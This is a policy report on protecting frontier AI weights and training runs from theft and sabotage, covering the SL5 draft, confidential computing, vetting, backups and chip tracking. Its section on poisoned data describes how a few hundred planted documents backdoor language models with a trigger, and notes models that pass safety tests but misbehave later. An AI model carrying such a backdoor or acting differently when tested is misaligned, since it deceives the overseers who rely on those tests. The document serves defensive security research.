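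The draft allows no public service on the isolated network, which avoids the problem of serving a model to large numbers of users. Thiergart had asked in 2025 whether a developer could keep running a model for users at SL5. Under the draft, it could do so only for its own staff. Its authors expect the value of the best models to come increasingly from internal research. Until that happens, a company that depends on paying customers would have to sell them a less capable model or keep a second copy of its best one under weaker protection, which would defeat the purpose of the isolated network.

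### Signed code and encrypted links

An intruder who gets into the enclave will want to run a program that finds and copies the weights. To prevent this, the enclave's chips run only code that the developer has tested and then signed with a cryptographic key. Nobody may open a live coding session there, not even the researchers who trained the model. The wider isolated network has looser rules, so people and AI agents can still write and try out new code quickly.

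Signing does not rule out what engineers call a composition attack. Even if every approved operation is harmless by itself, an attacker who controls the order may be able to combine several of them to carry data out. The draft describes two possible remedies. The chip's firmware could accept operations only in an approved sequence, or the developer could fuse many small operations into larger blocks and check that no combination of blocks leaks data. The draft leaves open whether either method is practical for ordinary training and research.

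The links between chips need protection too. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so chips constantly exchange data, which someone with access to the cables could record. Encrypting this traffic makes the recording useless. The draft also assumes that the host, the ordinary computer in which an AI chip sits, may be compromised. The chip must block the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and encrypt the results before restoring access. An attacker who has taken over the host's operating system would then see only encrypted data.

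Current chips do not fully meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host's processor to isolate memory and check code, whereas the draft requires the AI chip to control both. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, avoids this dependence, but it is not a product developers can order in bulk. Chip designers have to include such features before they send a design to the factory, so developers that want them in 2029 need to be talking to manufacturers now. The draft also leaves open whether enough suitable chips will arrive in time.

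### Two-person rules and staff vetting

Signing keys and enclaves do not protect the weights if the person who controls them works for someone else. The draft therefore requires two people to approve any critical operation on the weights or on the keys that protect them. The system can enforce this by giving each person only part of a key. The draft also requires at least two authorised people to be present in the protected rooms at all times.

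A rule of this kind prevents an insider from acting alone, so he has to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. If one custodian in a hundred were willing to help a foreign intelligence service, and the company paired custodians at random, only about one pair in 10,000 would consist of two such people. This illustrative figure assumes that the service cannot choose its targets. A patient service would try to recruit two people who often work together, which is a reason to rotate the pairs. The rule would not have stopped Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, because he took documents that he could open alone.

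The task force sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, to decide whom to trust with what. These levels apply to staff, while RAND's SL1 to SL5 measure how well a system is protected. SenL-1 covers ordinary office access. Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at SenL-4 must give notice of travel. SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights, who also accept restrictions on where they can work after they leave.

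Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. At the two highest levels, investigators also interview applicants and their references. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected rooms without an escort.

Private companies can't investigate the people they hire as deeply as a government can. According to Gekker and colleagues, the usual commercial check covers criminal records and past employment. A government clearance also covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use and sometimes medical history. People who lie to government investigators can face legal penalties, while those who lie to an employer usually risk only their job. This matters because states already place people in technology companies. North Korean operatives have obtained jobs in the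 United States with stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, sometimes using rooms full of laptops to appear to be working from inside the country.

Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also prevent some of the monitoring that the draft proposes. The task force has not settled how to vet foreign staff to an equal standard. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting may not be enough for SL5. Nevo cites the US nuclear regulator as a precedent for special screening rules in a private industry.

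Handing the task to a government creates other difficulties. Thiergart considers the US security clearance process too slow for AI companies. She also says that a very large share of their technical staff, including some who are irreplaceable, are not US citizens. Her impression comes from informal contact with the companies.

In 2026 US officials suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models, but dropped the idea from an executive order in June after companies objected, according to the law and policy site Just Security. A presidential memorandum that month instead directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, which could include help with vetting. That approach is easier to reconcile with an international standard than a ban based on nationality.

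### What confidential computing can and cannot protect

Encryption protects a file in storage and as it crosses a network, but a chip normally has to decrypt data before it can compute with it. Confidential computing is meant to protect data during computation by running the program in a protected part of the hardware that neither the operating system nor the machine's administrators can read. Before receiving any secrets, the hardware supplies an attestation, a cryptographic statement of what it is and what software it runs.

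*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that protects the weights in the host's processor, in the AI chip's memory, and on the links between the processor and the chip and from one AI chip to another. The AI chip releases the keys for a session only after attestation passes. A cloud administrator who logs in remotely, or malware in the host's operating system, should then be unable to read the weights.

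Confidential computing is valuable to a developer that runs its models on other companies' machines, as Anthropic does. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth among all AI security priorities. Customers also want it because it hides their questions from the provider's staff, so it may win a company business, which is unusual for a security measure.

The protection is much weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. Since 2025, researchers have published practical attacks that use such access to extract secrets from protected memory. According to researchers quoted by SecurityWeek, at least one of these attacks also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, because that attestation relies on the host's processor. Intel and AMD, which make such processors, replied that their products are not designed to resist attacks that need physical access.

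The weakness exists because manufacturers gave up resistance to physical attack so that confidential computing would slow machines down very little, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field. The user therefore has to trust the cloud company to guard its buildings. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds that a full fix requires changes to the processor itself, not just a software update. It also notes that the attacks require physical access to the machine, so well-guarded data centres are safer.

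Confidential computing can do a lot to protect a developer from ordinary criminals. Against a state that can recruit a technician in the data centre, its protection depends on locked doors and two-person rules. An inspector should not accept confidential computing as a substitute for these measures, and should also ask which stages of a model's training and use it covers. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, for example, covers only the period when a model is answering questions and leaves out risks such as insecure backups of the weights. Gekker and colleagues find that current projects also concentrate on answering questions, although training handles equally sensitive material.

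### Machines that only answer questions

A more ambitious idea is the secure weight module, a sealed machine that stores the weights and does all the computing with them. It takes in questions and returns answers, and its hardware has no command for reading the weights. Gekker and colleagues compare it to the sealed devices that banks and others already use to protect cryptographic keys. Those devices perform fairly simple calculations, however, while a weight module would have to contain the equivalent of a full AI chip.

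In the proposed design, the developer writes the weights once into a separate part of the memory. Fixed pathways let the chip compute with them but never copy them to the part that handles questions and answers. The machine has no operating system to attack, and a second circuit monitors for invalid operations. If someone tries to open the case, the machine erases its secrets. Such a machine might be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that certain leaks cannot occur, which is hardly possible for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

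The module would suit a service with many users better than the outbound cap does, because the weights could no longer be smuggled out in a large flow of answers. A rival could still use the answers to train a similar model, which is called distillation, or try to work out the weights from them. The proposal suggests returning less detail with each answer, adding a little random noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but it says nobody has yet done the basic research to show how much leaks through an AI model's answers. Training would still need an enclave, because it changes the weights constantly and the proposed module writes them only once.

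Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years for developing casings that can resist attack by a state's laboratories, and expect a complete module to take several years. They suggest a target of less than 10 per cent loss of speed. Someone would also have to hold the keys that let weights into the machines, which would give them considerable power over the model. Under today's confidential computing, the chip manufacturer usually has that role, which other governments may not accept.

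### The cost to research

The signing rule would slow research most directly. A researcher who wants to see why a training run is going wrong would have to write the code outside, wait for tests and a signature, and then wait for the result to come out under the cap, instead of opening a session on the machine and trying something. Thiergart warned in 2025 that the strict compartments of secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount. The draft limits the strictest rules to the enclaves to spare most research, but no one has published a measurement of how much it would slow a company down.

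Training spread over several sites would suffer even more. The chips in a training run normally share updates every few seconds, but the draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, and anything too large for the outbound cap has to travel on encrypted disks. A courier delivering one full copy a day of the illustration's 2-terabyte model would carry as much data as a line running at 185 megabits a second, but each update would arrive up to a day late. The draft suggests daily disk exchanges as a speculative option for some kinds of training and says that training across sites may prove infeasible. It leaves open the possibility of network links if someone could show that several encryption devices in a row can withstand attack by a state.

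A developer could avoid the problem by building one very large site, but the site would depend on a single power supply and give a saboteur a single target. Nevo estimates that full SL5 facilities for the United States would cost tens of billions of dollars. He proposes that the government own them and begin with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. The pilot sites could also house a model found to be dangerous after training.

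### Speed or an early start

The task force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. According to MATS, a research training programme where Thiergart is a mentor, her team is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers. Gekker and colleagues, who are less optimistic, expect a company to need about a year for SL3, two to three years for SL4 and at least five for SL5, with help from national security agencies. A company that started in 2026 would therefore reach SL5 in 2031 at the earliest.

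The estimates may differ partly because they use different definitions, since a company can have the buildings and chips ready before its whole organisation works at SL5. Both groups also have reasons to stress the urgency. The task force exists to promote SL5, and several of Gekker's co-authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies and disclosed this interest. The longer estimate still seems safer for planning, because the chips do not exist and the tamper-resistant casings alone could take four years.

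Developers have a serious case for putting speed first. A company that acted alone to secure its models would fall behind, as Nevo accepts, and would bear the whole cost while much of the benefit went to the public. It might also prepare for the wrong threat, since nobody knows which model will need SL5 or what chips that model will run on. If rivals with weaker security then took the lead, the most capable model would be easier to steal than before.

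The argument for starting early is that some protections take a long time to put in place. A company can change its access rules in a week, but it cannot put a shielded building around a working data centre or add a feature to chips it has already bought. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the present course, AI systems will probably automate AI research before SL5 exists. OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028, which is no later than the task force's target date for SL5.

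The two sides are partly arguing about different burdens. Preparing for SL5 mainly takes money, and Nevo argues that having the option does not in itself slow anyone down. Operating at SL5 slows research every day. A company could therefore order suitable chips and build the site now, run it at a lower security level, and impose the strictest rules only when a model requires them. This answers much of the developers' objection, provided someone shares the construction cost.

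It also makes the timing of the switch critical. If a developer waits until tests show that a model is dangerous and then needs six months to reach SL5, the weights will be less well protected during those months. The best open models trail the best closed ones by less than six months on average, so the strongest defences might be in place only after the weights had lost much of their value. Switching before training begins would avoid this, but companies have little reason to accept slower work unless their competitors must do the same.

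## Protecting training runs and data centres from sabotage

Limiting outbound data does little to stop a saboteur, who doesn't need to take anything. A saboteur can corrupt a model through its training data or code, secretly slow or spoil a training run, or disable the data centre, its power or its cooling. The owner learns of a fire within minutes, but may need weeks to suspect a spoiled run and may never find a flaw planted in the data. A site built to prevent theft may still lack protection against sabotage. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets different building rules for developers who fear only theft and those who also fear sabotage.

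### Poisoned data and altered code

Data poisoning means planting examples in the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. It can create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular word or phrase, called the trigger, appears in its input. Developers take much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would need more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would work regardless of model size. The team, from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing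 Institute, trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens. The researchers placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish. The attack was meant to have a harmless effect, making the model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about one token in 600,000 of the largest models' training data. If the attack had required poisoning 0.1 per cent of that data, the attacker would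 have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The team also poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. This taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests whenever the trigger appeared. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For Llama, this held even when the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

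The experiments undermine the belief that a huge training set protects a model by diluting the poisoned data, but they do not show that 250 web pages could sabotage a frontier model. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is easy to learn. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from early training would survive the later stages, in which developers teach a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. They consider earlier findings on this inconclusive, and in one of their own tests, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

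The developer may not notice a backdoor, because the model can score normally on any test that leaves out the trigger. Guessing the trigger is impractical, since three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form 125 trillion sequences. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, warns that China could use such methods against AI systems meant for US defence or critical infrastructure. It cites laboratory research on models that pass safety tests and misbehave later, but no actual attacks.

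Under the SL5 draft, developers would hold everything that arrives from outside in a staging area, physically separate from internal systems, to keep poisoned data out. Automated filters would examine the data there, and people would review what the filters flag, or a sample of it. People could not review all the data, since one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 6,500 years to read 260 billion tokens. Thiergart and colleagues wrote in March 2026, five months after the poisoning study, that the best available filters were insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They also warned of text that misleads the AI systems developers use to review code, and of attacks that corrupt software and training data together.

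Developers can also record where each data or code file came from, who changed it and which training runs used it. A cryptographic fingerprint of the file reveals any later change. If a supplier discovers that someone broke into its systems, the record shows which models were trained on its data, so the developer knows what to retrain. But the record cannot show whether a web page already contained poisoned data when the developer copied it, and a corrupt contractor can deliver poisoned examples under their own name.

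The draft does not yet include measures specific to AI models that sabotage their developer's research.

### Hidden faults during training

The best-known case of hidden sabotage took place at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges. Security researchers discovered the computer worm Stuxnet in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It reached control systems that had no connection to the internet and changed the speed of the centrifuges enough to damage them, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The centrifuges had an old design and often broke anyway, so the staff had good reason to blame poor parts or their own mistakes. Iran took about 1,000 of them out of service around the end of 2009, but outsiders do not know how many of those Stuxnet had wrecked.

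Large training runs also fail often without sabotage. Meta reported that the training run for one of its Llama 3 models had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. In six cases, a chip had produced wrong results without warning.

Suppose a saboteur had caused one extra failure a day. After a week the company would have counted about 61 failures instead of 54, a difference that chance could easily produce. After 54 days it would have counted 473 instead of 419, which would stand out, because chance would normally shift such a total by only about 20. But the company would have to know its normal failure rate, which is hard to know because a new model often trains on new chips with new code. A subtler fault could leave the model less capable than expected without interrupting training, and the researchers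 might blame their own design.

During training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. If the system adds a cryptographic signature to each checkpoint, engineers can tell whether anyone has altered the file since. The signature does not show that the training up to that point was sound, because a machine with a hidden fault also signs its faulty results.

Repeating part of the run elsewhere is a stronger check. Engineers load a checkpoint onto other machines, run the same code on the same data in the same order, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Even without sabotage, the two results rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. Engineers can make the calculation repeatable by giving up some speed. Otherwise, they have to decide how large a difference counts as suspicious, and a saboteur may be able to stay below that limit.

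The cost of the check depends on how much of the run the engineers repeat. Suppose they divide a run into 1,000 segments and repeat 100 chosen at random, which adds a tenth to the computing bill. If a saboteur has interfered with 100 segments, the engineers are almost certain to repeat at least one of them. If the saboteur has interfered with only ten, the chance is about 65 per cent. Repetition is therefore good at catching a long slowdown but can easily miss a few well-timed interventions. The engineers should choose the segments after the run has completed them, so that an insider cannot know which ones to avoid.

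Repeating a computation on a second set of machines misses any fault that both sets share. Poisoned data or altered code gives the same bad result on both, and chips that someone tampered with before delivery may do the same. When the results differ, engineers know which machines to examine, although they still have to prove who, if anyone, caused the fault.

### Attacks on buildings, power and cooling

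In the first days of March 2026, Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS said that drones had directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain. Fortune (2026) reported that AWS told customers the strikes had damaged buildings and disrupted power, and that water used to fight fires had caused further damage. Business Insider later obtained an internal AWS document, which Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* describes in Czech. At the worst-hit site, in Dubai, 14 racks of servers were out of action and five more were affected, water had entered the building and the cooling had failed. The document describes the hit on the second Dubai site as indirect, whereas AWS had said publicly that it was direct.

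Cloud companies spread each region over several sites, called availability zones, that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. In the Emirates the strikes disabled two of the three zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated the standard recovery plans, which rely on copies in neighbouring zones.

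AWS's outlook for recovery worsened over time. On 3 March it warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On 30 April it expected to need several more months. By then a second zone in Bahrain had failed, taking the whole region offline. On 15 September the company announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirates' zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). In late October, almost eight months after the first strikes, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found that services in Bahrain and parts of the Emirates were still unavailable. AWS planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

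These were general cloud sites. Ukraine's attacks on the Russian technology company Yandex were more directly relevant to AI development. Between 8 and 11 October 2026, drones hit three Yandex data centres, two of which housed the three supercomputers the company uses to train language models. Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026) cites a source in the Russian newspaper Kommersant who expected replacement equipment to take up to six months.

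Computing specialists feared that cooling systems that use outside air might have drawn soot into the supercomputers' electronics, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). They said that cleaning could take months and replacing the Nvidia chips could take years. Yandex announced on 26 October that all three machines were undamaged and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). The specialists were judging from outside, and Yandex has an interest in playing down the damage. Even by the company's account, the machines were not yet back in service 18 days after the first strike.

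An official planning for such an attack should assume that a badly damaged site will stay down for at least six months, and longer if the fighting continues. Closed models lead open-weight ones by less than six months on average, so a developer that trained everything at one site could lose its whole lead in a single strike.

A saboteur can also attack what a data centre depends on, such as a substation, a water supply or the cooling plant. Generators can cover a power cut for hours or days, but a new large transformer can take more than a year to arrive because manufacturers build them to order. A developer can avoid most of that wait by keeping a spare in a warehouse some distance away. Keeping spare pumps and chillers there also shortens repairs, but these spares don't help if a fire destroys the chips.

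Governments are also considering fortifying data centres and spreading them across more sites. The Emirates has considered putting data centres underground, and *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) reports that Ukraine is already moving digital infrastructure there. The Emirates may also split a planned five-gigawatt AI campus into a network of sites across the country, according to EnterpriseAM. Spreading sites out helps only if some of them are beyond the attacker's reach. Availability zones typically lie within about 100 kilometres of one another, and even the three Yandex sites, in three regions of Russia, were all hit within four days.

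Spreading work across sites works well for a finished model that answers questions, because another site can take over the traffic. It works much less well for training, especially under the SL5 draft's cap on the data that can leave a weight enclave over a network. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as most important, but a developer also needs a way to recover if deterrence fails.

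### Backups that a thief could copy

Recovery depends on copies that were made before the attack and that the attack did not reach. Yandex restored about 97 per cent of the affected customer data and lost the rest for good, but customers who had switched on its backup tools lost nothing, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. In September, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a notice from the database company MongoDB, told customers in Bahrain that they could neither move their workloads nor restore them from backups there.

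A rough calculation can show how many copies of a model's weights are worth the added risk of theft. Suppose that each year a site has a 5 per cent chance of being destroyed and a 2 per cent chance of having its weights copied by a thief. If the sites are equally well guarded and the risks are independent, the yearly risks are as follows.

| Sites with a copy | Chance of losing every copy | Chance that a thief gets one |
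|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 6% |

The second copy makes total loss 20 times less likely and doubles the risk of theft. The third adds the same risk of theft again but cuts the risk of loss by only a quarter of a percentage point. On these figures, one backup is worth having and two are probably too many. But the risks of losing each copy are not really independent. The Gulf strikes disabled neighbouring sites together, so a backup close to the original reduces the risk of total loss by much less than the table shows.

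Encrypting the backup and storing the key elsewhere reduces the added risk of theft, because a thief needs both. Suppose an unencrypted backup would raise the yearly risk of theft from 2 per cent to 4 per cent. If a thief has a one in ten chance of obtaining the key, an encrypted backup would raise it to only about 2.2 per cent. The developer can also divide the key among five custodians so that any three can rebuild it. The weights can then be recovered even if two custodians are lost, and a thief has to corrupt three. But the key also becomes a target. It may be only 32 bytes long, so a cap on outbound data that would delay a theft of the weights for months would not stop a theft of the key.

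A developer could ship its backups on encrypted disks, as the SL5 draft requires for any transfer that exceeds the outbound cap. With weekly shipments, a developer whose site was destroyed would lose about a week of training, plus the time needed to find other chips. Daily shipments would save more work but give a thief seven times as many chances to intercept one.

Hidden tampering makes it harder to decide how long to keep old checkpoints. To guard against theft, a developer would delete each checkpoint as soon as a newer one was safely stored. But if engineers take eight weeks to notice a fault, last week's checkpoint contains it too, and they need one from before it began. A reasonable compromise is to keep the newest checkpoint and a few older ones at widening intervals, all signed and encrypted. Early checkpoints are also worth less to a thief, because the model has learned less. If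 the fault is in the data, the engineers must remove the bad documents before they resume training, or the model will learn the fault again.

Where to put the backup is partly a political question. Ukraine protects state records by storing them abroad, and AWS holds more than 15 petabytes of data for over 60 Ukrainian organisations, according to Infobae. But a government that regards its leading model as a strategic asset may refuse to let even an encrypted copy leave the country. It then needs a domestic site beyond an enemy's reach, which a small country may not have.

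The backup site has to be as secure as the main one before anyone decrypts the weights there. Engineers can check the signature on an encrypted copy without decrypting it, but a full test of recovery requires running the model at the backup site. After an attack, a developer that is losing weeks of work will be tempted to restart wherever it can find chips. A state that wanted the weights might therefore damage a well-guarded site, hoping the owner would move them to a weaker one.

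## Keeping track of AI chips and trusting what is in them

Repeating part of a training run will not reveal a fault that every chip shares, so a developer also has to know who designed, made and handled its chips. A government that signs an agreement on AI also has to worry that a rival could train a forbidden model on undeclared chips.

Scher and Thiergart would track the chips rather than search for secret data centres, because they think hidden sites may be hard to detect and better methods of distributed training will let many small sites work as one. The chips, by contrast, come from a narrow supply chain. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in this chain have only one to three companies. The sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control have six to 59 manufacturers each.

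### From design to disposal

A chip begins as a design. A factory builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A packaging plant joins the finished chip to its memory, and another company puts it into a server. The server passes through shippers and dealers to a data centre, whose owner sells or scraps it some years later.

| Step | What can go wrong | Check | What the check can miss |
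|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Someone adds a hidden function | Independent review; two people approve each change | A small change among billions of transistors |
| Manufacture | The factory alters the design or makes extra chips | Take samples apart and compare them with the design; count wafers, rejects and finished chips | Altered chips outside the sample; good chips reported as rejects |
| Packaging | Someone substitutes a counterfeit part or copies the chip's secret key | X-rays and electrical tests; witnesses when the key is installed | A very good copy; a key stolen unseen |
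| Shipping | A dealer diverts the chips, or someone opens the crate | Seals, signed handovers, a check on arrival | A buyer who resells the chips later |
| Installation and use | A technician alters firmware, adds a part or removes chips | Attestation, visits, location checks | An attacker who extracts the chip's key |
| Disposal | An owner sells working chips as scrap | Witnessed destruction; cancelling the chip's entry | Dead chips handed over in place of working ones |

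Inspectors can easily miss extra production if a factory overstates how many of its chips are faulty. Suppose a wafer holds 60 large chips, of which 15 are faulty. A factory that reports 20 faulty chips can keep five good ones from each wafer, so 1,000 wafers would give it 5,000 unrecorded chips. Scher and Thiergart give a site with that many chips as an example of one that could contribute to a large distributed training run. Inspectors therefore have to count the rejected chips too, and watch the factory destroy them.

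The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires buyers to test for counterfeits, carry out physical inspections and use tamper detection. It also calls for lists of approved manufacturers and applies the same duties to subcontractors. Buyers should use several suppliers where feasible, but this isn't feasible at many steps in the supply chain.

Attestation can catch counterfeit chips and altered firmware. In Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, the chip signs measurements of its firmware, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values, daily or on demand. A chip with circuits altered at the design stage could still pass, because its key and firmware would be genuine. The tool's attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the older Hopper generation, so many chips already in use need other checks.

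### Registering chips and checking a sample

An agency could keep a register of every advanced chip, listing its identification number, owner and location. Owners would report when they sell, move or scrap a chip. Belfield proposes starting an international agreement on chips with such a register, then adding a documented chain of custody with random audits, and later security features on the chips.

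Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips, 2 per cent of which are missing, and inspectors look for 150 of the listed chips, picked at random. Each has a 98 per cent chance of being in place, so the chance that all 150 are in place is 0.98 to the power of 150, or just under 5 per cent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing.

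| Missing from 100,000 chips | Chance that a check of 150 finds a gap | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 95% | 150 |
| 500 | 53% | 600 |
| 100 | 14% | 2,950 |
| 8 (one typical server) | 1% | 31,000 |

Sampling works well for detecting large diversions but is nearly useless for finding a single stolen server. The sample size needed depends on the share of chips that are missing and hardly at all on the size of the register. If 2 per cent of the chips on a register of 5 million were missing, a random check of 150 would have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss, but by then 100,000 chips would be gone, enough for a very large data centre. To have the same chance of detecting 2,000 missing chips, inspectors would have to check about 7,500.

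Inspectors also have to spread the sample over all sites, even though visiting a few sites and counting many chips at each is cheaper. If all the missing chips belong to one of 50 sites and the inspectors visit five, they have only a one in ten chance of visiting that site, however carefully they count.

An owner who has sold some chips could put copied labels on dead ones, or borrow working chips from another site for the day. Inspectors can detect copied labels by asking each chip to sign a fresh random number. Borrowing is harder if owners must declare every location before inspectors draw the sample, and if inspectors arrive at short notice.

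An owner could also hide working chips by reporting them as scrapped, unless someone checks the reported failures too. If 3 per cent of 100,000 chips fail in a year, 3,000 leave the register legitimately, more than the 2,000 in the example.

Sampling from a register cannot find chips that were never on it. Informants may be the best source of information about those chips. A bill that the US Senate has passed would pay people who report illegal exports 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An agency would need to offer similar rewards, and to protect informants whose own government is cheating.

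### Locating a chip by its reply time

A chip can also give evidence of its location without a visit. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is therefore at most 750 kilometres from the server, since the signal has to travel there and back.

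The chip is usually much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in empty space, cables take detours, and signing takes time. These delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer, so a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

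How useful this check is depends on geography. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it can't be in mainland China. A chip that replies to a server in Hanoi that quickly could still be in China, because the border is less than 200 kilometres away. To show that it was not in China, a chip in Hanoi would have to reply within about a millisecond, which leaves almost no time for network delays and for signing the reply.

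A smuggler can't make a signal travel faster, and passing the reply through a machine near the server doesn't help, because the random number still has to reach the chip and come back. But if the smuggler extracts the chip's secret key, a small computer near the server can sign in its place while the chip works on another continent. Scher and Thiergart call protecting this key the main security issue. Because a reply shows only where the key is, tamper-resistant hardware or occasional visits are needed to ensure that the key is still in the chip.

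Location checks also conflict with the strongest protection for model weights, because chips on the isolated network described in the SL5 draft cannot respond to a remote server. Inspectors could instead place a sealed checking server inside the site or rely on visits.

A chip that passes every check may still be doing something an agreement forbids, because its location doesn't show what it is computing or for whom. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman cites reports that Chinese developers use advanced US chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips would be where the register lists them. The US Commerce Department introduced rules on such remote access on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Belfield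 describes a proposal to send challenges to randomly chosen chips and treat a late answer as a sign that the chip is busy. An auditor could then tell whether a chip was in use, but not what for.

### Smuggling and the Chip Security Act

US politicians want location checks mainly because of smuggling to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had complied with export controls. One of its customers, the Singapore company Megaspeed, is under investigation for smuggling chips to China, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

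In the largest recent prosecution, the US Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet, puts the value of the servers and technology at $2.5 billion. If all of that had gone on eight-chip servers at an assumed price of $300,000 each, it would have bought about 67,000 chips. The charges are allegations, but sampling could detect a diversion of this size. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* also mentions a November 2025 indictment over chips allegedly sent through Thailand and Malaysia.

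The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the informants bill, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. Prosecutions and press reports cover only the smuggling that somebody noticed, so they can't show what share of all chips is smuggled.

The Chip Security Act is the main US proposal for checking exported chips. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December 2026 to the act's inclusion in the annual defence bill, the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. The act was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

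The act would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, so supporters overstate its requirements when they describe it, as they often do, as a location-tracking law. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the version a House committee passed by 42 votes to none in March did not force companies to build in tracking or remote shut-off. The department could also waive some of the rules if they threatened US competitiveness.

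*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the same version, which lists periodic on-site audits as one of about four options and gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so owners could move chips before the auditors arrived. The objection is sound, though the department could still order surprise visits.

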